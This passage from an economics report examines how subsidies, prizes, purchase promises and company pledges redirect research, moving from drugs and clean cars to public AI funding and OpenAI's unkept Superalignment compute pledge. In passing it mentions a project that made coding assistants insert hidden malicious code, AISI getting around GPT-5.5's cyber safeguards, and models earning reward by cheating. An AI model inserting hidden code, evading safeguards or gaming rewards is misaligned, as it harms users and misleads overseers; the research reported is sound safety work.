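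Other industries have a milder version of this problem, because training a scientist takes years and the supply of scientists can't rise as quickly as funding. Austan Goolsbee argued in 1998 that a large part of American government spending on research had gone into higher pay for scientists and engineers rather than more research. A lab with a fixed stock of chips also faces a limited supply, even if it never buys or sells compute.

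### Additionality

A policy's additionality is the extent to which it causes work that would not otherwise have been done. In the example with unlimited supply, the firm claims the subsidy on about 123 units of work but would have done 100 of them anyway, so only 19 percent of the subsidised work is additional. The subsidy may still be good value, because it costs the government about 12 units of money and produces 23 extra units of work, or 1.9 per unit of money.

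Suppose the firm also reclassifies 50 units of its other research so that they qualify. Declared effort then rises by 73 units, which makes the policy look more successful from the outside. Real effort still rises by only 23 units, and the government gets 1.4 extra units of real effort per unit of spending instead of 1.9.

More reported research can therefore mean new work, work moved from another area, company or country, or old work under a new name. Moving work is enough if the aim is to change the order in which technologies arrive, but not if the aim is more research overall. Relabelling serves neither aim. To tell these apart, economists have to estimate what companies would have done without the policy.

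### Larger markets and new drugs

Drug companies work on diseases with large markets, but a good drug also enlarges its own market, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Acemoglu and Linn separated the two by using changes in market size caused by the ageing of the American baby boom generation. The market for drugs used mainly by the young shrank and the market for those used by the middle-aged grew, regardless of what the companies did.

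They sorted prescription drugs into 33 categories and used surveys from the late 1990s to estimate how much people of each age spent on each category. They kept these patterns fixed, so a category's potential market changed only with the number and incomes of people of each age. They then compared these changes with the drugs the Food and Drug Administration approved between 1970 and 2000.

Acemoglu and Linn found that a 1 percent larger potential market was associated with about 4 percent more new non-generic drugs, and with 4 to 6 percent more drugs containing an active ingredient new to the American market. A 1 percent rise in the potential market was also associated with a rise of about 4 percent in actual sales, so new drugs grew roughly in proportion to sales. Adjusting for federal research funding or for deaths from the diseases in each category made little difference. When they let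 each broad class of drugs follow its own trend over time, the estimates stayed similar but became too imprecise to rule out chance under their main method.

Companies can't easily get a drug with a new active ingredient approved by relabelling an old project, so the study is good evidence that real research responded to the money. It is weaker evidence that total research grew, because the method compares drug categories with one another and removes anything that raised or lowered approvals in all of them at once. Companies might have developed more heart drugs by working less on antibiotics. The extra drugs may also have been less useful on average than the ones companies would have developed anyway.

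The effect may not reach early research either. Acemoglu and Linn found no significant link between the size of the American market and pharmaceutical patents, though they did find one with later market size across rich countries. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that companies respond more to profit in the later stages of development. They cite Amy Finkelstein's similar finding that three policies that made vaccines more profitable led to more clinical trials but had weaker effects on patents.

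*Market Size and Research* (Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, 2021) examined the research that precedes drug development. It used Medicare Part D, which added prescription drugs to the public health insurance of older Americans, and found no causal relationship between market size and biomedical research over the following decade. A larger market thus seems better at getting companies to finish drugs than at changing which questions scientists study.

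### The Orphan Drug Act

The United States has also paid for neglected drug research more directly, through the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which covers drugs for conditions that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. The Act gives companies a tax credit that originally covered half the cost of clinical trials. If a company succeeds, it also gets seven years without competition from the same drug for that condition. In the example's terms, the credit lowers c and the exclusive period raises V.

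Frank Lichtenberg and Joel Waldfogel found in 2003 that deaths among people with rare diseases fell relative to deaths among others after the Orphan Drug Act, and Acemoglu and Linn report that the pair attributed this to the Act's incentives. Better diagnosis or existing drugs could also have contributed to the fall. Wesley Yin's 2008 study measured research more directly and found a lasting increase in new clinical trials for the more common of the rare diseases, but a much more limited response for the rarest. A tax credit reduces the cost of a trial, but a company still needs enough patients to buy the drug.

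A company can't start a new trial just by relabelling old work, so at least part of this response was new or relocated research. But the definition of a rare disease leaves room for relabelling. A company can seek approval for a narrow subtype of a common disease, or for a rare condition as the first use of a drug with a much larger market. Botox began as a treatment for involuntary muscle contractions and became famous for smoothing wrinkles. The research behind such a drug is real, but sales in the larger market might have paid for it without the Act, so a count of orphan drugs overstates how much research the Act caused.

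### Fuel prices and clean cars

The best evidence that prices can redirect research comes from the car industry. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) tracks the patents of 3,412 firms and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005. It counts patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and those on internal combustion engines as dirty. To leave out minor inventions, it includes only inventions with patent applications in Europe, Japan and the United States.

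Fuel prices differ between countries mainly because of tax, and different countries matter to different car companies. The researchers estimated each company's exposure by averaging fuel prices across countries, with more weight on those where it had sought more patents before 1986. German prices therefore counted for more if a company had filed mostly in Germany. The researchers could then compare companies that faced different changes in fuel prices in the same year.

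A 10 percent higher fuel price was associated with about 10 percent more clean patents and 6 percent fewer dirty ones. In 2005 there were about 60 clean patents for every 100 dirty ones, so these changes amount to roughly six more clean patents and six fewer dirty ones. The total barely changes, which suggests that research was redirected rather than added, as in the fixed-supply column of the table. In the 1980s, when there were 10 clean patents for every 100 dirty ones, the same percentages would have meant one more clean patent and six fewer dirty ones.

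Relabelling probably explains little of this, because patent offices assign the technical classes that the team used. Moving a laboratory abroad would not affect the results either, because the team counted each company's patents wherever its inventors worked. But a company might have hired clean-engine researchers away from a less exposed rival, and the team could not tell this apart from training new ones. The evidence is also weaker for fuel taxes alone than for fuel prices as a whole. In the main analysis, a 10 percent higher fuel tax was associated with 4 percent more clean patents, but the effect was not significant under two other statistical methods.

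Aghion and colleagues also found that companies tended to continue the kind of research they had already done, and to follow other companies whose inventors worked in the same countries. In their simulation, total clean knowledge, measured by accumulated patents, would not overtake dirty knowledge until well after 2030 if fuel prices stayed at their 2005 level. A permanent 40 percent increase in fuel prices would bring this forward to 2020. This tendency to continue past research keeps companies in an old technology, but it speeds up the change once enough of them have begun to switch.

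Public research subsidies for cleaner transport had no significant effect on clean patents. They were associated with more patents on fuel-efficient combustion engines, which the researchers called "grey". Most of the subsidy money was for energy efficiency, and governments' definition of cleaner transport included better versions of the old technology.

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

With a purchase promise, the government pays only for success, so it does not have to guess which project will work. In an advance market commitment, donors promise to add to the price of a future vaccine if it meets a technical standard and the company sells it cheaply in poor countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) reviewed the first such commitment, which they had helped to design, in *Advance Market Commitments*.

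The promise addresses what economists call hold-up. Once a company has paid for research and a factory, buyers can bargain the price down until it no longer recovers those costs. A company that foresees this may build too small a factory or not develop the vaccine at all. The promise is hard to design because a sole supplier with a small factory could still collect all of a simple per-dose subsidy, only more slowly.

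In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Companies had to accept ten-year contracts that capped the price at $3.50 per dose. Each company's share of the fund depended on how much of the expected annual need of 200 million doses it promised to supply. GSK and Pfizer each initially promised 30 million doses a year, which entitled each to 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million.

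The vaccine reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. But vaccines that covered the strains common in developing countries were already in late-stage trials when the donors made their pledge, so most of the research came before the promise. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that, without a valid counterfactual, they do not know whether or when companies would have developed the vaccines anyway. They argue that the vaccine was so cost-effective that the commitment would have been worthwhile even with only a small chance of speeding up the vaccine's use. This is a good argument for the spending, but it doesn't help estimate how much research the money caused.

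There is better evidence that the promise increased production and access. Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which GAVI also bought for poor countries, but without such a commitment. Coverage in those countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine, and shortages were less severe. At the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. A comparison with one other vaccine cannot rule out other causes, but the result is consistent with the scheme's design, which paid companies to supply doses.

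A third company, the Serum Institute of India, qualified with a cheaper vaccine in 2019. This is the closest the scheme came to producing a new vaccine, though the project also received substantial direct funding. Purchase promises remain mostly untested as a way to start research on distant targets. In *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (2022), Kremer, Levin and Snyder conclude that the best design differs markedly with a product's stage of development. Distant targets may bring larger benefits, but it is harder to win political support for them. Companies with nearly finished products have more reason to lobby, and a politician may be out of office before a distant target is met.

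### What carries over to AI

AI developers also choose their projects for profit, so they would probably do less of one kind of training if it became more expensive and more of it if it became more rewarding. How much they would respond is unknown, and learning this from experience would be harder than in medicine or the car industry.

One reason is that training budgets are mostly secret and developers decide how to label their own training, whereas a drug approval or a patent is a public record, and someone outside the company decides what it covers. A payment for each chip-hour of forecasting research would reward a lab for describing general training as forecasting, and a tax on training for AI research would reward it for describing that training as ordinary software engineering. Governments considering taxes or subsidies for particular kinds of AI will therefore find it easier to pay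 for results they can test than for effort that companies report.

But results are also harder to define than in medicine, where a trial can show whether a vaccine protects children against named strains of a bacterium. A government that paid for better forecasting might also get better AI research because of spillover. This can happen without any dishonesty, as with the fuel-efficiency patents, where the improved combustion engines met the terms of the subsidies. Purchase promises suit narrower products better, such as a tool that repairs a specified class of software flaws and passes tests the developer has not seen.

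Aghion and colleagues had thousands of firms to compare, but there are fewer than ten leading AI developers, so one company's change of strategy could hide a tax's effect or be mistaken for one. A government could partly solve this by randomly choosing which of several neglected areas to support first, then comparing them with the areas still waiting. A small group is easier to negotiate with, however, and the vaccine commitment began with only two suppliers.

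The incentive can remain strong in an industry with few firms. Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues (2023), in *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices*, found that customers' environmental concerns pushed car-related companies towards clean inventions more strongly where competition was stronger. The leading AI developers are few but compete hard, so they may respond quickly to customers or governments that offer to pay for something different.

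The scarcity of chips matters mainly because a subsidised project can take compute from other work. If a subsidised forecasting project takes compute from automated AI research, the subsidy changes the order in which the two abilities arrive, both by speeding up forecasting and by delaying automated research. If the compute comes from safety work, the subsidy may leave the public worse off. The lab chooses which work loses compute unless the government attaches conditions to the rest of the lab's allocation and can check that they are met.

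AI development moves quickly, so taxes, subsidies and purchase promises could change research sooner than they do in other industries, but governments may act too slowly for them to be useful. A new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval, while an AI developer can change its mixture of practice tasks for the next model. Three years passed between the vaccine pledge and the first contracts, about the time between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A promise to buy a product with a fixed technical specification could be obsolete before anyone signed the contract. Developers might also have built the product for other customers by then, so the promise would pay for nothing new.

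## Public money and public computing for chosen AI capabilities

Governments already pay for some AI research, mostly through grants and free computing time. Much of this support goes to science, software security and alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Some economists and AI researchers want governments to support a wider range of abilities, from forecasting to tools that make workers more valuable. The main difficulty is finding work that companies would not have done anyway.

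### How public money reaches an allocation decision

A grant pays for work before anyone knows whether it will succeed, so it suits university teams that could not otherwise start. Free computing time on a public machine has a similar effect, except that the recipient can't spend it on salaries. A prize pays only the winner, so each team must weigh its costs against its chance of winning. A team that must spend $3 million and has a one-in-four chance of winning needs a prize of at least $12 million to break even on average. An advance purchase commitment, like the one for the pneumococcal vaccine, pays out gradually as the product is used. No government appears to have tried one for an AI capability.

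Governments also buy AI for their own use, and can refuse models that don't meet their requirements. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. This gives developers that want federal contracts a reason to spend training effort on meeting those requirements. Officials decide what counts as neutral, so the requirement can easily follow the politics of whoever is in office.

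Tax rules are the least targeted of these tools. In the same month, Congress again let companies deduct the full cost of their American research in the year they pay for it, instead of over five years. This makes forecasting research and automated AI research cheaper by the same proportion, so it favours neither. A tax break for forecasting alone would encourage companies to relabel other research as forecasting.

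### Alignment grants in Britain

The largest public programme aimed directly at alignment is the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, charities and companies. Later partners raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

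More than 800 applications arrived from 42 countries. Staff assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team strength, and shortlisted 101. The AI Security Institute (AISI) helped the shortlisted teams revise their plans, and expert reviewers and a board then chose 60. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and averaged about £450,000 if the awards used the whole fund. Some teams could also get cloud computing credits, and DIGIT reports up to £5 million of these. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, once a team has reported on its milestones. This gives AISI some control over how the money is used, but teams must cover their first costs themselves.

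The projects are too recent to judge by their results. When the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the awards, it expected to open another round in the summer. It has since said in *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A researcher who moves into alignment for a two-year grant may therefore have to leave the field when the grant ends.

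It is also unclear how much of this research would have happened without the funding. For its smaller Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project, AISI asks applicants for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. Applicants have an obvious reason to claim this. A better test would be to find out how many of the 41 teams that were shortlisted for the Alignment Project but received no grant did their research anyway. If most did, the programme led to less new research than its list of projects suggests.

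Some of the funded work could also make models more capable. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a training method whose outcome would be easier to predict and steer. They will also test whether a change to the model's design can speed up training and improve performance. If it can, any developer could use it to get a more capable model from the same compute.

### ARIA's change of course

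The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British agency that funds high-risk research, has been more open about the problem of additionality. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aims to use mathematical proof to show that software and control systems behave as intended. ARIA planned to give £18 million of this to a non-profit that would develop the machine-learning abilities the programme needed. It paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, then cancelled the award before choosing a winner.

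David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, explains the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Over the previous year, every leading model had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought many of the abilities he had planned to fund would arrive soon "by default". In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that ARIA's programmes are supposed to pursue goals that are unlikely to be achieved without the agency, and by that test the £18 million no longer had a purpose. Funders rarely stop so late in a competition, and ARIA probably saved money that would have duplicated company research. But it was acting on a forecast, and if the companies' progress had stalled, the programme would have lacked an important component.

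ARIA moved its effort to open-source tools for proving software correct and to cybersecurity, where companies may have less reason to do the work. Such a proof starts with a specification, a precise statement of what a program may and may not do. If the proof succeeds, no input can make the program break the specification, although the specification may be incomplete. Writing these proofs has been extremely slow. Proving seL4, a small operating-system core, correct took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or about 340 lines per person per year.

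AI models can now do part of this work, and nobody has to trust the models, because a small separate program can check a finished proof. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), which invites proposals for £20 million of funding, cites a test in which general language models produced verified programs for 82 percent of tasks in one programming language and for 44 and 27 percent in two others.

The call seeks three to six teams to build secure software components and one independent team to attack them. Each builder would receive about £2.5 million to £3.5 million. The work runs in eight-week cycles, with six weeks of building, one week of attacks and one week to review the results and choose the next target. ARIA expects teams to budget up to £200,000 per cycle for compute. Eight cycles fit between September 2026 and November 2027, so compute could take up to £1.6 million, roughly half a typical award.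 The short cycles let ARIA change targets as models improve, which a fixed purchase contract would not allow. On its main programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA still promises to name the successful applicants "in the coming months" and is keeping the call open to more builders.

ARIA expects AI companies to train their models with its open-source tools. A valid proof covers every input, including those a set of tests might miss, so a model would find it harder to earn a reward by cheating. Dalrymple says both sides would benefit, since models that are better at proofs will also make the tools more useful. The tools also give developers a publicly funded source of training tasks with checkable answers, the kind they already favour. Practice at long proofs might improve a model's mathematics and programming generally, including the programming involved in AI research, though nobody has measured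 by how much.

### A prize for repairing software

The United States had already shown that proofs can protect real machines. In its HACMS programme, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid researchers to rebuild vehicle control software, including a helicopter's, with formally verified components. Expert attackers then failed to break into those components.

In 2023, DARPA launched the AI Cyber Challenge, which offered $29.5 million in prizes to teams building systems that find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. Seven small companies received $1 million each to take part, seven finalists won $2 million each in 2024, and the top three shared another $8.5 million in August 2025. Paying some teams early opened the contest to groups that could not have afforded to work for two years on the chance of a final prize.

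In the final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. Each task cost about $152 on average, far less than a specialist would charge. DARPA had the finalists publish their systems as open source and offered another $1.4 million for putting them to use in critical infrastructure.

The challenge drew effort to a useful application, but it depended on general models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which donated access. It is therefore weak evidence about whether a prize can change how those companies train their models. The challenge also rewarded both finding and repairing flaws, and anyone, including attackers, can read the published code.

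### Who gets time on public computers

Researchers who want to study large models often lack the chips to do it. In January 2024, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's university research, launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The pilot gives researchers and teachers access to computers, data and models that federal agencies and companies provide.

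The NAIRR Pilot instructions for the first call gave priority to "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", which covered testing, interpretability and resistance to attack, and listed fit with this theme among the selection criteria. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* lists thirteen focus areas for the next call, which opened in May 2024. Safety, reliability, security and privacy together made up one of them, and others included cancer treatment, manufacturing and farming. A funder can change a programme's direction this quickly because it only has to rewrite a call, so a later official can reverse the change just as easily.

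About 900 research teams and educators used the NAIRR pilot in its first two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (Bruch, 2026). Some of their work concerns safety. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes one project that lets researchers examine the internal computations of large models and another that found ways to make coding assistants insert hidden malicious code. Other teams used the pilot to identify crop pests and plan cancer treatment. The number of users shows that researchers wanted access. NSF says much of the work might otherwise have been difficult or impossible, but without a comparison group it is unclear how much of it depended on the pilot.

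Companies that donate computing time can also choose what it is used for. Microsoft offered up to $3.5 million in cloud credits for drug discovery, new materials and chip design, as AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions* reports. Chip design is one of the capabilities Forethought would restrict.

NSF is now trying to make the pilot permanent. In September 2026, it announced $35 million over five years for a centre to run NAIRR, which still has no permanent legal status, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. It has also announced a $100 million programme for up to ten regional computing hubs, in which NSF pays for coordination and training, and states, universities, charities and companies contribute the computers. The agency doesn't expect to match the leading developers. Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF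 official, said in FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda* that NSF would be "priced out" of the most powerful systems and would aim for the level below.

European governments have built larger public machines. JUPITER, in the German city of Jülich, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 advanced Nvidia chips, about 5 percent of the number OpenAI had around the time of GPT-5. It belongs to EuroHPC, a partnership between the EU and national governments that also runs a network of "AI factories", centres that offer computing time and technical help. Start-ups and small companies can apply for free time, from about 5,000 chip-hours for a first trial (worth $10,000 at $2 per chip-hour) to more than 50,000 for large projects (more than $100,000). These rules mainly favour certain types of user and let applicants choose which AI capabilities to work on.

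In one case, the EU also chose which ability to fund. Its Large AI Grand Challenge asked European companies to train large language models that emphasized European needs. Four winners, selected from 94 proposals in 2024, shared €1 million and 8 million hours of computing time. One of them, the Latvian company Tilde, released an open 30-billion-parameter model in 2025 that focuses on smaller European languages. Proficiency in Latvian is a specific ability with a small market, so the leading developers had little commercial reason to prioritize it, and Tilde needed computing time more than money. This makes the model a fairly convincing example of public support producing work that would not otherwise have been done.

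Public priorities in the United States have moved towards AI for science. In its 2026 budget request, the White House named AI as one of three priorities for NSF, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), while asking for a 57 percent cut to the agency as a whole. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reports that the final bill rejected the cut. In July 2026, the administration promised $5 billion for AI in science, but Kovac (2026) notes in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that total federal research funding was due to fall in 2027. So a larger AI budget can take money from other science, and it may not add anything to safety.

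### Abilities that proponents want governments to fund

Forethought's list of helpful abilities contains none of the usual scientific goals. It would have governments support AI for:

- forecasting, including warnings about what further AI progress will make possible;
- policy analysis, to find possible responses and predict their effects;
- ethical deliberation, for example about whether AI systems can have experiences that matter morally;
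- trades and agreements between companies or governments;
- rapid education, so that decision-makers can keep up with events.

The reasoning is that human judgement will not speed up when technology does, so officials will need help to understand events and respond in time. Some of these abilities would be useful even if a rival had them. For example, if an AI can find a treaty that leaves two hostile countries better off, each country gains when the other has the AI too. Forethought suggests grants, prizes and advance purchase commitments tied to benchmarks, or direct development by an international project.

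These tools suit some capabilities better than others. An agency can score forecasts against events and test a tutoring system by measuring what students learn, but there is no agreed way to score ethical reasoning. If a panel awarded a prize for it, developers would learn to produce arguments that persuade the panel. Grants to several groups with different views would be safer, because the funder would not have to define the right answer in advance.

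Companies already do some of this work. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a system that drafts statements to help groups with opposing views find common ground. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. A government that wanted more work on agreements might get better value by funding trials in real negotiations, which companies have less reason to run, than by funding another such system.

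In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson argued that developers put too much effort into replacing workers and too little into tools that help them do more skilled work. Such a tool might let a nurse handle a case that now needs a doctor. They proposed public funding for research on such tools and a government centre of expertise that could advise schools and health programmes on which ones to adopt.

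They also wanted equal tax rates on hiring a worker and on buying equipment or software. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo had estimated in 2020 that the effective American tax rate was at least 25 percent on labour but about 5 percent on equipment and software. Suppose a worker can do a task for $100 before tax and software can do it for $110. After tax, the worker costs $125 and the software about $116, so the company automates the task even though the worker is cheaper before tax. Equal rates would remove this incentive without requiring an official to decide which AI tools are good for workers.

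*Steering Technological Progress*, by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, argues that it can be worth giving up some output for technology that raises wages, because redistributing income is costly and incomplete. If redistribution cost nothing, governments could let technology develop in the most productive direction and compensate the losers. The benefit of steering technology towards workers declines once AI has reduced the economic value of labour far enough, and redistribution then becomes the better policy. The argument therefore supports funding worker-friendly AI during a transition more than as a permanent goal.

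A funder would struggle to apply this to a model, because the same coding model can help a junior programmer do senior work or let an employer hire fewer juniors. Public schools and hospitals could apply it more easily, since they can decide how staff use a tool as well as which tool to buy.

### Contracts with the AI companies

Most of the programmes above pay people outside the leading developers. IFP also proposes that the US government pay the developers themselves, through contracts with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department that tests advanced models. The contracts would cover priority research and security work, and could subsidise compute for alignment teams or pay for better monitoring of models.

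Paying a developer has a practical advantage over offering time on a public supercomputer. An alignment team needs access to the company's newest models, and companies are reluctant to let those leave their own machines. The drawback is that public money is hard to keep separate from the company's own. Suppose the invented lab was already spending 50 of its 1,000 units on safety when the government paid it for 20 units of safety work. The lab could count 20 of those 50 units as the paid work and do no more safety work than before.

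| What the lab does | Safety work | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Before the contract | 50 | 950 |
| Cuts its own safety spending by 20 units | 50 | 950 |
| Keeps its own spending and obtains extra chips | 70 | 950 |
| Keeps its own spending but can't obtain extra chips | 70 | 930 |

If the lab cuts its own safety spending by as much as the public contributes, safety gains nothing. A contract can require the lab to keep paying for its original 50 units of compute, but this doesn't help if the lab was going to expand to 70 anyway. If chips are scarce, the lab will also want to be paid more than the cost of the compute, because it gives up what those chips would otherwise have earned.

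The Institute for Progress (IFP) calls for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to have a budget of at least $84 million a year and 184 staff. IFP had earlier estimated that even a limited version of the center, with basic evaluations and standards, would cost $26 million. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill that the House science committee approved in June would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody yet knew exactly what the center would require. The 2027 spending bill that covers the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, was still a draft in mid-November, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026).

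More money would not make CAISI independent. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April 2026 the White House removed the center's new head after four days, and in June it stopped the center from publishing its model assessments. An office under that much political control might award contracts based on which companies the administration likes. Published selection rules and outside reviewers, such as those AISI used for its grants, would make such favoritism harder.

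### When a small sum matters

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported after first-quarter results. IFP's $84 million is roughly what the four would spend in an hour.

That comparison exaggerates the gap, because most of the $725 billion pays for data centres and equipment that also serve cloud customers and other businesses. A fairer measure is how much compute CAISI could buy. If each of its 184 staff cost $250,000 a year, $38 million of its budget would remain. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent about 2,200 chips for a year, less than half a percent of OpenAI's stock around the time of GPT-5. Anthropic's safety work may use about $700 million of compute a year, if the 6 percent share from its one sample week applies to all the research, training and internal compute in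 its filing. CAISI's entire $38 million would increase that one company's safety compute by about 5 percent.

Spending $84 million on compute can do little to change a large developer's allocation. The same money goes further where little other funding is available. The Alignment Project supported 60 teams, many of them in fields such as economics and learning theory, for less than the price of some training runs. A small sum can also pay for something that everyone can copy. Once a team has proved a security component correct and published it, thousands of organisations can install it without paying for the proof again.

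Testing is another good use, because its results can influence much larger decisions. For example, OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after AISI got around them. CAISI could do similar work, but it has to hire people whom AI companies would pay far more. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI should attract these experts for short "tours of duty".

Public money can also attract private money. NSF is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to develop open AI models for science. But Nvidia sells the chips that such projects use and might have supported similar work without NSF's money. An agency that seeks matching funds will find them most easily for projects that already interest companies, such as defensive security or AI for science. Public money would probably have to cover most of the work on ethical deliberation.

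## Company pledges to give safety a share of compute and staff

AI companies control far more compute than any of these public programmes can buy. A tenth of OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending for 2025 would be about $900 million, several times the sum of the budgets for Britain's Alignment Project and Safeguarded AI programme and the $84 million a year that IFP wants for CAISI. A company can therefore do more for safety by changing its own allocation than most governments can with grants, and some companies have promised to make such changes. These promises are voluntary, and the team behind the best-known one lasted less than a year.

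### What OpenAI promised in 2023

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team and aimed to solve the problem in four years. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on vast amounts of compute. They also planned to test their methods, partly by deliberately training misaligned models and checking that the methods detected them.

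OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligent AI. The words "to date" limit the promise to compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which may have included chips it had ordered but not yet received. The South China Morning Post left those words out of its report, so a reader could think OpenAI had promised a fifth of all the compute it would acquire by 2027.

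Even the exact wording allows several schedules. According to a source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the team never learned whether it would get 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or a percent or two at first and most of the compute in the fourth year. The table applies these schedules to a lab that starts with 1,000 units of compute a year and doubles that amount annually.

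| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of each year's compute | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,000 |
| 20% of the original amount, every year | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| 5% of the original amount, every year | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| 2% of the original amount for three years, then the rest | 20 | 20 | 20 | 140 | 200 |

The most generous reading of the pledge gives safety 15 times as much compute as the least generous. If the pledge refers to the original amount, safety's share of compute also shrinks as the lab grows. A steady 200 units is 20 percent of the lab's compute in the first year but 2.5 percent in the fourth.

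OpenAI described the team's work as an addition to its existing work to make ChatGPT safer and limit misuse, bias and other harms. But it gave no figure for that existing work, so outsiders had no baseline for measuring an increase.

### What the team received

About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its compute came from the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute, but the sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely turned the team down. Neither OpenAI nor the executives the sources named responded to Kahn's requests for comment.

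The team had about 25 members near its end. It published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. Five sources said access to compute worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members removed Sam Altman as chief executive, who returned within days. Another source said the team had lacked compute from the start. Once Sutskever was gone from daily work, nobody on the team had enough influence to secure its share of compute.

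Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other work.

Kahn's sources were anonymous and Leike had just resigned in protest, but their accounts agree on the main point, and Leike made his complaint under his own name. A more serious gap in the evidence is that Kahn's sources described what one team received, while OpenAI had promised the compute to a problem it expected many teams to work on. OpenAI could therefore argue that related work elsewhere in the company also counted. The four years don't end until July 2027, and the announcement gave no total or schedule that would let anyone check whether OpenAI was keeping the pledge.

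After Leike's criticism, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they wanted to increase safety work to match the stakes of each new model. Kahn says their approach puts much more emphasis on testing models in development than on theoretical ways to make more powerful future models safe. A company that shifted its safety work toward testing in this way could keep the same share of compute and staff for safety while ending most of the research that the pledge was meant to support.

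### The call for a third of research budgets

In the October 2023 paper *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent researchers called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use, considerably more than OpenAI had promised. *Science* published a revised version the following May. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, also called on leading developers to devote a third of their R&D to safety.

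Bengio and colleagues wanted spending on safety to be comparable to spending on capabilities. They did not calculate how much research the problem needs, so the fraction they proposed is better understood as a statement of priority. It also covers more than OpenAI's pledge did, because it includes ethical use and applies to a research budget, which pays for salaries and data as well as compute.

The invented lab uses 600 units for work other than serving customers. Giving a third of them to safety would mean 200 units, four times the present amount. If its total compute stayed the same, the lab would have to cut experiments and training runs by 27 percent, from 550 units to 400. That would probably delay its next model, which helps explain why no leading developer appears to have adopted the proposal.

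A practical objection is also that experienced safety researchers are scarce, so a team that suddenly received four times as many chips might run bigger experiments without having better ideas. This objection weakens as AI systems take on more of the research, because a lab could then use chips for work it can't hire people to do. The Superalignment team was counting on this in 2023. Anthropic's claim that Claude leads 26 percent of its R&D suggests that compute may now limit safety research more than it did then, although nobody has shown that AI systems are as useful for alignment as for ordinary engineering.

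### What the 2026 figures count

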